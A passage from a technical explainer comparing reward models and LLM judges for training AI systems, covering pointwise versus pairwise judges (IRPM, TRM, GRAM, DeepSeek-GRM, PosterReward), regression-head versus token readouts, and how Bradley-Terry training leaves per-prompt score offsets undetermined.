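Suppose, for example, that four evaluations of the better egg answer give it 8, 7, 6 and 5, and four evaluations of the worse one give it 7, 5, 5 and 3. The score of 8 gets a reward of 0.91 and the score of 7 gets 0.81, although both are well above the worse answer's average of 5. A 10 would get even more. The judge therefore learns to move its scores for good answers towards the top of the scale and its scores for bad ones towards the bottom, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can strengthen the effect. Bai and colleagues found the same drift to the extremes when they tried a similar reward for TRM.

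IRPM-Mean, the version that worked best, uses almost the same rule as PaTaRM, with a margin δ. An evaluation gets a reward of 1 if its score is on the correct side of the other answer's average score by more than δ, and −1 otherwise.

With δ = 0, the better answer's scores of 8, 7 and 6 each earn 1, and its 5 earns −1 because it only equals the worse answer's average. The worse answer's 7 earns −1 because it exceeds the better answer's average of 6.5, and its other scores earn 1. GRPO then computes advantages separately for each answer's four evaluations. Training makes the overly harsh evaluation of the better answer (the 5) and the overly generous evaluation of the worse one (the 7) less likely. The reward doesn't encourage exaggerated scores, since a 10 for the better answer earns no more than a 6.

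Jian and colleagues developed PaTaRM at about the same time. Their judge writes criteria for each case and achieved an average relative improvement of 8.7% over its base models on two benchmarks.

Song and colleagues trained IRPM on about 21,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, in which people marked the preferred response as "better" or "much better". They set δ to 0 for "better" and 1 for "much better". This adjustment raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average on two benchmarks from 72.9 to 74.0. Training the judge to write a score without a critique lowered the average to 71.6. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so nothing in the training makes an 8 mean the same thing across prompts.

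### IRPM's results

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks: RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and PPE. J1 and EvalPlanner are pairwise judges that reason before they choose.

| Judge | Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before IRPM training | One output | 73.8 |
| IRPM-Mean-32B, one evaluation | One output | 77.2 |
| IRPM-Mean-32B, average of eight | One output | 81.3 |
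| EvalPlanner-Llama-70B | Two outputs | 75.1 |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | Two outputs | 81.8 |

IRPM comes close to J1 only with eight evaluations per response. The judges were also trained on different data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the input.

Song and colleagues then used IRPM as the reward model for training Qwen2.5-7B on questions from WebInstruct. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. Final accuracy was lower when the reward model was RRM, a pairwise reasoning judge, or an older Skywork model with a regression head. All three runs used the same policy and training questions, but the reward models differed in much more than their input.

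For each group of eight outputs, IRPM made eight evaluations, while RRM made 32 comparisons, four for each output. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B as the policy, IRPM raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 53.3% to 65.0%. A model trained with the correct answers, on four times as much data, reached 66.6%.

### A new checklist for each image

VisionReward uses the same questions for every image, whereas TRM writes its own to fit each case. For a generated image, Bai and colleagues instruct TRM to write about 8 to 14 yes/no criteria that fit the prompt and the image, judge each one, summarise the results and give a final score from 0 to 10. The score is not a sum of the answers, because TRM may also count serious faults that its checklist missed.

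TRM trained on both ratings and comparisons. It first learned from about 48,000 cases with checklists and scores, which a stronger model wrote and human experts reviewed. It then trained on about 4,000 comparisons, evaluating each image in a pair eight times with a reward rule much like IRPM-Mean's.

The benefit of the second stage, training on comparisons, depends on how one counts ties. On MMRB2, a benchmark of image comparisons, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B gave both generated images the same score in 56.6% of pairs, and TRM did so in 20.7%. Bai and colleagues report that TRM's accuracy is 67.9% excluding ties and 63.9% when a tie earns half credit. With half credit for ties, training on rated cases raised accuracy from 53.5% to 62.8%, and training on comparisons added only 1.1 points. The comparisons helped more on the benchmark's edited images, raising accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2%.

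TRM's scores also stayed varied as the policy improved. Bai and colleagues trained the image editor SenseNova-U1.5 with TRM and, in a matched run, with EditScore-72B, a judge with eight times as many parameters. After 300 steps, the spread of scores within a group had fallen by 14.9% with TRM and by 50.5% with EditScore. But the two editors scored almost the same on the ImgEdit benchmark, at 4.52 and 4.51, so the extra variation brought little visible benefit, and some of it may have been noise.

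### Can training replace the missing rival?

Critics object that a judge that sees one output at a time misses small differences between outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) strongly supports this objection. When GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs from the same prompt tied. GPT-5 then compared the responses side by side in 3,662 tied pairs where one was better by the study's reference standard. It chose one over the other 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

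The paper attributes most of these ties to the coarse scores, not to an inability to tell the responses apart. But the second test both asked GPT-5 for a choice instead of a score and let it see the two responses together. Averaging repeated separate scores for the same pairs would help show how much each change contributed.

Some ties are also correct. Bai and colleagues point out that in many benchmark pairs the two generated images are about equally good, and that a pointwise judge can give them equal scores. A judge that must pick a winner rewards the policy for favoring one of them anyway.

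Advocates reply that comparisons can teach a pointwise judge to notice small differences. On MMRB2's edited images, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B was 51.4% accurate when it compared pairs and 30.9% accurate when it scored images separately. The second figure is so far below chance that ties probably counted as errors. TRM's 58.2% is higher than both, but the much larger, untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 65.8% by comparing pairs. Bai and colleagues did not train a pairwise judge on the same data, so the gap between trained pointwise and pairwise judges is unknown.

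In a closer comparison by Song and colleagues, IRPM averaged 77.2 on two benchmarks and a pairwise judge trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 78.9. But the pairwise judge had 70 billion parameters, and IRPM had 32 billion.

A judge can learn from training that a few minutes matter when boiling an egg, then use that knowledge to score an answer it sees alone. But training can't supply information that appears only in the other output, such as a conflicting total in the cable-bill problem.

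## With the same data and backbone, does the readout change accuracy?

In published comparisons, regression-head and generative judges usually differ in more than the readout. Measuring the effect of the readout alone would require training two judges from the same backbone on the same labels, with the same input and amount of computation.

Suppose that both judges receive one output, write no reasoning and train with the Bradley-Terry loss. One scores the output through a new head with the weight vector w. The other uses the log-odds of "yes", which equal (w_yes − w_no) · h. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight vector, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One step of gradient descent then makes these changes:

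change in w = −ηG

change in w_yes − w_no = (−ηG) − (ηG) = −2ηG

In the token version, w_yes − w_no changes twice as fast as the head's weights because training updates both w_yes and w_no. If a developer copied w_yes − w_no into the head and doubled the head's learning rate, the two judges would give the same scores throughout training, provided the model doesn't share its output weights with its input layer. In this narrow test, choosing a readout amounts to choosing starting weights, and any difference in accuracy comes from what the output layer learned in pretraining.

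Advocates of generative reward models usually want to change more than the readout. For example, they may also have the model write an analysis or compare two answers directly. These additions change the computation or the input, so a study that includes them doesn't test the readout alone.

### What each study held fixed

The table lists six comparisons, each between two judges that start from the same backbone. One benchmark, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), has one part with human preferences between chatbot answers and another with answers to problems that have a checkable solution, in subjects such as mathematics, science and code. Another benchmark, RMB, tests whether judges prefer helpful answers and avoid harmful ones.

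| Comparison | Labels | Outputs in the input | Written reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' mathematics verifiers: head, "yes" token | Same | One for both | None | About equal, or slightly better for "yes" |
| GRAM's baselines: plain head, plain "A"/"B" judge | Same | One for the head, two for the tokens | None | Head ahead by 2.5 points on familiar data, tokens by 5.9 on RewardBench |
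| Plain head, full GRAM | Same, but GRAM has an extra training stage | One for the head, two for GRAM | None | GRAM ahead by 11.0 on RewardBench |
| DeepSeek's standard reward model, DeepSeek-GRM | Shared, but GRM has more data | One for the head, all for GRM | GRM only | Head ahead by 5.3 on PPE, GRM by 11.1 on RMB |
| DeepSeek's pairwise head, pairwise generative judge | Shared, but the generative judge has more data | Two for both | Generative judge only | Head ahead by 3.8 on PPE, generative judge by 6.6 on RMB |
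| PosterReward: head, "yes" token | Not fully matched | One for the head, two for the token | None | Head ahead by 0.9 and 1.2 on two poster tests |

The comparison of mathematics verifiers comes closest to changing only the readout, and the verifiers' nearly equal accuracy fits the algebra above. The other comparisons show larger differences, but they also change more things besides the readout.

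### GRAM's two baselines

In the GRAM paper, Wang and colleagues trained a plain head-based judge and a plain generative judge on 40,000 and then 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested both on 1,000 held-out comparisons from the same dataset and about 3,000 from RewardBench. With either amount of training data, the head-based judge was more accurate on Unified-Feedback and the generative judge was more accurate on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy after training on 400,000 comparisons, for two sizes of Llama backbone.

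| Judge | Unified-Feedback, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | Unified-Feedback, 3B | RewardBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Head with an added language-model loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| Plain generative judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| Full GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 83.6 |

The plain head's lead on familiar data is small for a test of this size. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 68%, each figure has a standard error of

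√(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, so a lead of 2.5 points could be chance. The head also led by 3.0 points at the smaller size, which makes chance less likely. The generative judge's lead on RewardBench is harder to dismiss. It was about 6 points at both sizes, and at 8B the generative judge was ahead in all four of the benchmark's categories, by 4.7 to 7.9 points.

However, the input changed along with the readout. The head scored each answer separately, while the generative judge received both answers and replied "A" or "B". The judge ran on each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so each answer went through the backbone twice instead of once. The averaging may have removed some errors due to position bias.

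Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of the training task. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a head a strong, simple signal, so a capable backbone can overfit to details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. They argue that the variety in the generative judge's input, which combines a task description and two answers in one sequence, makes training harder and that the model generalises better as a result.

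The second row of the table tests part of this explanation. The head-based model in that row was also trained on an ordinary next-token loss, which should discourage overfitting. At 8B, this raised its RewardBench score by 3.3 points without changing the readout, closing more than half of the gap to the generative judge. But at 3B, it lowered the score by 1.6 points. Overfitting may explain part of the gap at 8B, but adding this loss doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

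### What GRAM's extra stage adds

On RewardBench, the full 8B GRAM model scores 11.0 points higher than the plain head and 5.1 points higher than the plain generative judge. Most of the 5.1-point lead comes from GRAM's first training stage, which trains the model to write responses. When Wang and colleagues removed this stage, GRAM's score fell by 3.9 points. Label smoothing seems to matter less, since it raised the plain generative judge's score by only 0.7 points.

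A separate experiment suggests what the model learns from writing responses. The team gave each judge 100,000 unlabelled pairs, which varied between judges, and then 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

| First stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General responses, without summaries | 67.4% |
| General responses, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

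Most of the judge's improvement came from training it to write other kinds of text, and training it to write summaries added more. After this training, the model apparently needs fewer labels to learn which responses people prefer.

None of the head-based judges had this practice, although a developer could run the same first stage and then replace the output layer with a head. The 11-point lead therefore reflects a different readout, a different input and an extra round of training. The experiments don't show how well a head would do after the same first stage.

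### DeepSeek's five judges

Results from DeepSeek point the other way on some tests. For their work on DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues trained five judges on Gemma 2 27B:

- **DeepSeek-BTRM** is a standard reward model.
- **DeepSeek-PairRM** has a head that compares two answers.
- **CLoud-Gemma** is the team's version of Critique-out-Loud, with a written critique and a head.
- **The pairwise generative judge** receives two answers, writes a judgement and names the better one.
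- **DeepSeek-GRM** receives all the answers and scores each one in writing.

The table gives accuracy with a single judgement per case. The RMB columns cover the tests with two answers.

| Judge | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable problems | RMB, helpfulness | RMB, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | 68.3 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | 65.8 | 64.8 | 83.3 | 55.5 |
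| CLoud-Gemma | 67.1 | 62.4 | 81.1 | 66.1 |
| Pairwise generative judge | 64.2 | 58.8 | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 64.7 | 59.8 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

On PPE, the head-based BTRM averages 67.5 over the two parts, and DeepSeek-GRM averages 62.2. Even with 32 evaluations per case and a second model to discard the worse half of them, DeepSeek-GRM reaches only 65.2. The order reverses on RMB, where DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.0 and BTRM 57.9. BTRM slightly leads at picking the more helpful of two answers, but the reversal comes from harmlessness, where it scores 51.0%, about chance.

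The same pattern appears between PairRM and the pairwise generative judge, which both receive two answers. PairRM leads by 3.8 points on PPE but trails by 6.6 on RMB. The number of answers a model receives therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

CLoud-Gemma helps separate the effect of the readout from that of the written critique. Like BTRM, it scores one answer through a head, but the head's input also includes a critique. It averages 64.8 on PPE and 63.4 on RMB, both about halfway between BTRM and DeepSeek-GRM, so roughly half of the difference between those two models appears when a critique is added and the readout stays the same.

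Besides the critique, the judges differed in training data. They shared a pool of 237,000 labelled examples, but the head-based judges did not train on its ratings of single answers. The two generative judges also had an earlier training stage, with about 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 written evaluations. The model that writes CLoud-Gemma's critiques trained on the instruction data too. BTRM and PairRM, which did not train on the instruction data, did worst on harmlessness.

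Instruction data might teach a model which requests an assistant should refuse, so the gain on harmlessness could come from the data instead of the critiques. Liu and colleagues found that training first-stage DeepSeek-GRM without the instruction data lowered its average over four benchmarks from 68.8 to 63.3, but they did not train a head-based judge with the same data.

DeepSeek-GRM also led on ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which judges assess one response at a time and some responses contain errors. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.2% and BTRM 69.3% on ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one. Here again the generative model had relevant training that the head lacked, in this case on ratings of single answers.

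### Two totals that appear to have changed places

DeepSeek's RewardBench results can't be used to rank BTRM, PairRM and DeepSeek-GRM, because the paper gives inconsistent figures. Its summary lists 81.7 for BTRM, 87.1 for PairRM and 86.0 for DeepSeek-GRM. But in the detailed table, BTRM's four category scores (96.7, 86.2, 75.7 and 89.8) average 87.1, and PairRM's (95.5, 86.8, 52.3 and 92.0) average 81.7. Either the two totals or the two rows of category scores were swapped. The detailed table probably contains a copying error as well, since it gives CLoud-Gemma and the pairwise generative judge identical scores in all four categories.

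The mistake affects one of the paper's main claims. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM, with a single judgement, beats the other judges on the average of four benchmarks, with 69.9 against BTRM's 68.6. If BTRM's RewardBench score is really 87.1, its average becomes

(87.1 + 68.3 + 66.7 + 57.9) / 4 = 70.0

and DeepSeek-GRM's lead disappears. DeepSeek-GRM would still come out ahead with repeated voting.

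### Why the head did better on checkable problems

The largest gap on PPE is in programming. On the benchmark MBPP-Plus, BTRM picked the correct solution 68.8% of the time and DeepSeek-GRM 50.1%, no better than chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that heads pick up hidden features of problems and answers, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to examine an answer thoroughly.

Another of their experiments supports the second half of this explanation. When they added the correct answer to the input, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% across all the checkable problems, and from 50.1% to 86.6% on programming. The model could usually score an answer correctly when it had a reference to match it against, but it often failed when it had to work out the solution itself.

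The voting results are weak evidence that a regression head can detect something the critiques miss. The meta reward model that screens DeepSeek-GRM's evaluations has such a head, and the verdict depends more on it when the system keeps fewer evaluations.

| Evaluations kept, out of 32 | PPE, checkable problems | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| Best 16 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Best 8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
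| Best 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

As the head's influence grows, accuracy on checkable problems rises towards BTRM's 66.7, and accuracy on RMB eventually falls towards BTRM's 57.9. The generated evaluations are the same in every row, so the change must come from the head's selection. The head may detect that code is sound even when the model can't explain why in words, or it may rely on superficial features that happen to accompany correct answers in these tests.

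A generative judge with a stronger backbone can overcome the weakness. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges with GRPO. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 72.9% on PPE's checkable problems and averaged 69.6 over both parts, ahead of BTRM on each measure. Much of J1's lead over DeepSeek-GRM comes from the larger model, because the backbone, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 65.8 on PPE before this training, already 3.6 points more than DeepSeek-GRM. The paper attributes the lead to J1's training method and synthetic data.

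### Differences within one kind of readout

Two judges with the same readout can differ on PPE by more than the 5.3 points between BTRM and DeepSeek-GRM. Whitehouse and colleagues list another regression-head model built on Gemma 2 27B, from Skywork's 2024 series, that averages 55.6 on PPE, 11.9 points below BTRM. Skywork trained it on about 80,000 comparisons, while BTRM's larger training set included Skywork's data. On RewardBench, the same Skywork model scores 94.1, well above either figure for BTRM. A researcher who used it to represent all regression heads would conclude that they are far better than DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench and far worse on PPE.

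The training algorithm can matter as much as the data. EvalPlanner and J1 are both generative judges trained on the same 22,000 synthetic comparisons, EvalPlanner with DPO and J1 with GRPO. At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner averages 54.1 on PPE and J1 averages 59.8, a difference of 5.7 points. At 70 billion parameters, the difference is only 1.7 points.

These gaps are a reason for caution about any single matched experiment. If a research group put more effort into training its generative model than its head-based baseline, the baseline may score several points below what it could reach. Most of the results also come from one trained model per design, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary between training runs.

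The 8-billion-parameter J1 also scores 59.8 on PPE, close to the 60.9 of ArmoRM, a head-based model of the same size. Whitehouse and colleagues put ArmoRM's training data at about a million comparisons. This suggests that written reasoning can make up for a shortage of labels, but J1 started from a newer Llama model and could compare the two answers directly.

### Posters and videos

For images, the closest comparison comes from PosterReward, in which Lai and colleagues built all their judges on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. PosterReward-Lite scores a single poster through a head. PosterReward-Pairwise receives two posters and answers "Yes" or "No", and the probabilities of those tokens give the preference.

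The pairwise version follows RewardDance, an earlier image judge, in giving its verdict before its reasons. This order avoids the collapse of probabilities that happens after reasoning, and it lets the developer stop the model before it writes the explanation. So neither of the two poster judges needs to write anything at test time.

The team tested them on human preferences in two sets of posters. The Basic posters come from image generators that did not contribute to the training data, and the Advanced posters come from generators that did.

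| Judge | Input | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PosterReward-Lite, head only | One poster | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| PosterReward-Pairwise, "Yes" or "No" | Two posters | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Head with a written analysis | One poster | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| PosterReward, head with an analysis improved by GRPO | One poster | 86.7 | 86.0 |

The regression head leads the token-based judge by about one point, even though it doesn't see the other poster. The ranking doesn't reverse on unfamiliar generators either, though GRAM's results suggest it would. One difference from GRAM's test is that Lai and colleagues counted each order of the posters separately, so their token-based judge didn't benefit from averaging the two orders.

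The two judges' training differed. All of the pairwise judge's weights were trained, on 160,000 comparisons with explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 246,000 analyses of single posters. The head-based judge was trained only on preference pairs, using LoRA, which freezes the backbone and trains small matrices added to it. These differences seem to favour the pairwise judge, which makes the head's narrow lead more notable. But a one-point lead is too small to show that heads are better, and the two judges' inputs also differed.

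The three versions in the lower half of the table all score one poster at a time through a head, so the gains there come from the written analysis rather than a change in readout. Adding the analysis improved accuracy by 1.8 points on Basic and 0.8 on Advanced, and training it with GRPO added another 1.0 and 0.2. But the model that writes the analysis first learned from Gemini's examples, so the analysis adds knowledge from a stronger model as well as extra computation.

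The benefit was smaller or absent on ordinary images. On HPDv3, a large set of human preferences, accuracy rose from 77.1% with the head alone to 77.8% with the finished analysis. On the image-generation part of MMRB2, it fell from 60.5% to 59.6%. An analysis that concentrates on typography and layout may not help much with photographs.

Training data mattered far more than the readout or the analysis. HPSv3, an earlier image judge that also has a regression head, scored 72.9% on the Basic posters and 41.2% on the Advanced ones, where it was 44 points behind PosterReward-Lite.

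The tests of video judges by Lian and colleagues, described earlier, compare a linear head with the probability of "yes" more directly, because both judges scored one video at a time. Both failed in similar ways at matching videos to prompts, while heads that used other hidden states did far better. In these tests, the choice between a linear head and the probability of "yes" mattered less than where in the backbone the score came from.

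### Which explanation fits the results?

One proposed advantage of generated judgements is that the output layer keeps knowledge from pretraining that a new head must relearn. The tests without written reasoning provide little support for this. The mathematics verifiers were about equal, the poster judge with a head was slightly ahead, and both simple video judges failed. However, these models were trained on thousands of labels. None of these tests trained both readouts on only a few hundred examples, where pretrained weights should help most.

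GRAM's plain generative judge is the exception, with a lead of 5.9 points on RewardBench. If it generalised better because it had to process two answers in one sequence, a head that receives two answers should also generalise better. DeepSeek's results allow a rough check, because PairRM and BTRM use the same backbone and labels but only PairRM processes two answers at once. PairRM scored 2.2 points lower than BTRM on PPE and only 0.3 points higher on RMB. On RewardBench one of the two leads by 5.4 points, but the inconsistent totals make it impossible to tell which. Processing two answers together therefore did not bring a general improvement, at least when the judge had a head.

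The case for extra computation is better, because PosterReward and CLoud-Gemma add written text while keeping the head. The text raised accuracy on posters and harmlessness but lowered it on PPE's checkable problems, where the critic often couldn't work out the right answer. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' mathematics verifier wrote analyses that did find errors, and it beat the head-based verifier. Written reasoning seems to help when the model can do the checking that the task requires. In all of these studies the model also trained on additional examples of good analyses, so some of the benefit may come from better training data rather than longer reasoning.

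Wang and colleagues trained a head that receives one answer and a token-based judge that receives two, so their models differ in both input and readout. A more decisive test would train the other two combinations on the same 400,000 comparisons from GRAM's training set. If the head scored about 80 on RewardBench with both answers, up from 74.1 with one, the input would explain the gap. If the token-based judge reached 80 with only one answer, the pretrained output layer would be the better explanation.

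## Ratings, comparisons and the meaning of an absolute score

A score of 3 can come from a regression head or from the log-odds of "yes", but in either case its meaning depends on the training labels. Raters who mark every answer on the same five-point scale give the model a common standard for all prompts. Comparisons usually record only which of two outputs to the same prompt is better, so a model trained on them can give a 3 to poor work on one prompt and a 1 to good work on another.

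### The missing zero

Let s(x, y) be the score of output y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any amount that depends on the prompt but not on the output. Adding c(x) to both scores in a comparison leaves the predicted probability unchanged:

P(A beats B) = σ((s(x, A) + c(x)) − (s(x, B) + c(x))) = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B))

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this probability, so adding c(x) doesn't change the loss either. More comparisons of the same kind can't determine c(x), because it cancels in every one of them. The constant b in a regression head also cancels, but b is the same for all prompts, while c(x) can differ between prompts.

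Suppose a developer wants to keep outputs with a quality of at least 2 on a common scale. The model's scores are 3 points below the true quality for the easy prompt and 2 points above it for the hard one.

| Output | True quality | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question: correct and well explained | 4 | 1 |
| Easy question: correct but terse | 3 | 0 |
| Hard proof: serious gap | 1 | 3 |
| Hard proof: wrong from the first line | −1 | 1 |

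A threshold of 2 should keep both answers to the easy question and discard both proofs. With the model's scores, it keeps only the proof with the serious gap. But the two scores for each prompt differ by the same amount in both columns, 1 for the easy question and 2 for the proof, so the loss is the same and the model would get 100% on a benchmark of comparisons.

A real model can't have an arbitrary c(x) for each prompt, because it uses the same weights for all of them. The offsets depend on how the backbone generalises. For example, a model might give higher scores to every answer to a technical prompt, and within-prompt comparisons would not correct this.

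Sun, Shen and Ton prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that, with enough comparisons and under some regularity conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores approach the true rewards up to an additive constant. Their error bound applies to the difference in score between two outputs that are paired in the same way as the training data. If the two outputs in each training pair always answer the same prompt, the bound allows a different constant for each prompt.

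### Which uses survive

An unknown offset is harmless wherever a system only compares outputs to the same prompt.

| Use | What the system computes | Effect of c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The highest score for one prompt | None |
| DPO pairs | A high and a low score for one prompt | None |
| GRPO | Each score minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation | None, because the mean rises by c(x) and the standard deviation stays the same |
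| Comparing two policies | The difference between their average scores on the same prompts | None |
| Reward-weighted regression | A training weight of e^score for every output | Multiplies the weights by e^c(x) |
| Filtering | Each score against one shared threshold | Can keep bad outputs and discard good ones |
| Reporting quality | The score itself | The number has no fixed meaning |

Reward-weighted regression trains a generator to imitate its own outputs, giving more weight to those that score higher. Liu and colleagues tested it on a video generator alongside DPO. An offset of 2 in a prompt's scores would multiply its weights by 7.4, so prompts with high offsets would dominate training even if their videos were no better.

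Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order. Their condition includes the order of outputs to different prompts, so the model in the example does not meet it. Best-of-n only needs the right order within one prompt. GRPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the middle output an advantage of 0, while scores of 1, 2 and 9, in the same order, give it an advantage of −0.56.

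### Ratings against comparisons on the same videos

If ratings also produced more accurate judges, developers could use them for everything. Testing whether they do requires both ratings and comparisons of the same outputs, which few datasets have.

For the VideoReward dataset, Liu and colleagues hired annotators to compare pairs of videos on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. The same annotators rated each video from 1 to 5. The dataset has 182,000 pairs, made from 108,000 videos by 12 generators. The team trained a Bradley-Terry model on the comparisons and a regression model on the ratings, using growing subsets of the data. The Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on held-out pairs at every data size. Their explanation is that annotators could often see a difference between two videos they had rated the same.

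The held-out labels were also comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on comparisons. Results are more mixed on GenAI-Bench, which contains short clips from older generators, and VideoGen-RewardBench, which the team built from newer videos. When the test includes ties, the evaluation treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold chosen to maximise accuracy.

| Test | Ratings | Comparisons, plain loss | Comparisons, loss with ties |
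|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, without ties | 71.1 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench overall, without ties | 70.2 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| Visual quality, without ties | 73.6 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Visual quality, with ties | 54.2 | 52.3 | 60.5 |
| Motion quality, without ties | 65.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Motion quality, with ties | 61.2 | 59.4 | 64.6 |

Ratings and comparisons did equally well as labels on the older clips, but on the newer ones comparisons were clearly better for motion quality when ties were excluded. When the test included ties, the plain Bradley-Terry model, which had learned only to separate videos, did worse than rating regression on visual and motion quality.

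### The matched test on text

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), the NVIDIA team whose reward model combines rating regression with the Bradley-Terry loss, ran a similar test on text in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two responses to a prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness, and then said which response was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). After the team removed pairs on which annotators disagreed, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

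The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This supports the explanation that Liu and colleagues gave for videos. Another 7.4% of samples had different ratings but no overall preference.

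The team tried two ways to use the strength m of a preference, which is 1, 2 or 3. One requires a larger gap between the scores:

margin loss = −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected − m)

The other gives strong preferences more weight:

scaled loss = −m log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected)

The scaled loss pushes the scores in a "much better" pair apart three times as hard as those in a "slightly better" pair with the same score gap. All the models in the table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

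| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

On RewardBench, ratings beat comparisons by 1.5 points when the loss ignored the strength of the preference, and by 0.3 points when the scaled loss used it. The benchmark has 2,985 cases, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the kind of label matters less than whether training uses all the information in it.

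The video result only partly fits this conclusion, because plain comparisons did well there without recording the strength of each preference. Liu and colleagues had far more data, and many comparisons that record only which output is better may be as informative as a few that also record how much better it is. They also tested their judges on human preferences, whereas many RewardBench cases contrast a correct answer with a wrong one or a refusal with a harmful reply. Ratings may capture those larger differences well enough.

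Ratings also can't fully replace comparisons. When Wang and colleagues converted their ratings into comparisons, Bradley-Terry models trained on the converted labels were weaker than those trained on real comparisons. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time apply different expectations from people who rank them.

The two kinds of training produced scores in very different ranges. The regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, the range of its training ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The team's best model started from this regression model and was then trained on comparisons. Its scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to 2.65. Some of the wider range may come from ExPO, a final step that moves the weights further in the direction in which training has already moved them. But nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss keeps scores on the old scale.

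Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering by an absolute threshold. They say Bradley-Terry scores allow only relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt. Even if a regression model's scores stay between 0 and 4, they may not be calibrated, so responses that score 3 may not deserve a 3 on average.

### A loss that includes ties

Wang and colleagues made annotators choose a winner, to encourage them to look for small differences, then discarded the 22% of pairs whose averaged preference was zero. Liu and colleagues let annotators record ties and trained on them.

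Their loss uses the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter θ greater than 1. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^−d)

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With θ = 1, ties have a probability of zero and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model returns. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5, which gives these probabilities:

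| Score gap d | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |

A therefore needs a lead of log 5, or about 1.6, to have an even chance of winning outright. In the ordinary model, any lead gives it more than an even chance.

The formulas also explain why training on ties brings scores together. The tie probability equals (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins), so the gradient of a tied pair's loss with respect to d is

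P(A wins) − P(B wins)

This is zero when the scores are equal and grows with the gap between them. At a gap of 2 it is 0.57, which pulls the scores strongly back towards equality.

On VideoGen-RewardBench, the new loss raised accuracy with ties by 8.2 points for visual quality and 5.2 for motion quality, with little change on pairs that had a winner. It still doesn't set a zero point for the scores, because all three probabilities depend only on the difference d, so c(x) cancels and a tie between two terrible videos has the same effect as a tie between two excellent ones.

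### Comparisons across prompts

The offsets stop cancelling when an annotator compares outputs for different prompts. In the earlier example, the model gives the terse answer to the easy question a 0 and the flawed proof a 3, so it predicts that the terse answer has a 5% chance of winning. Based on the true qualities of 3 and 1, the chance is 88%. If annotators choose the terse answer, the loss is large, and training moves the two prompts' offsets closer together.

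To remove the separate offsets, the comparisons must link every prompt to every other, either directly or through a chain. With 1,000 prompts, that takes at least 999 links, and many more in practice because each judgement is noisy. One constant for the whole dataset is still unknown, but a developer can allow for it when choosing the threshold.
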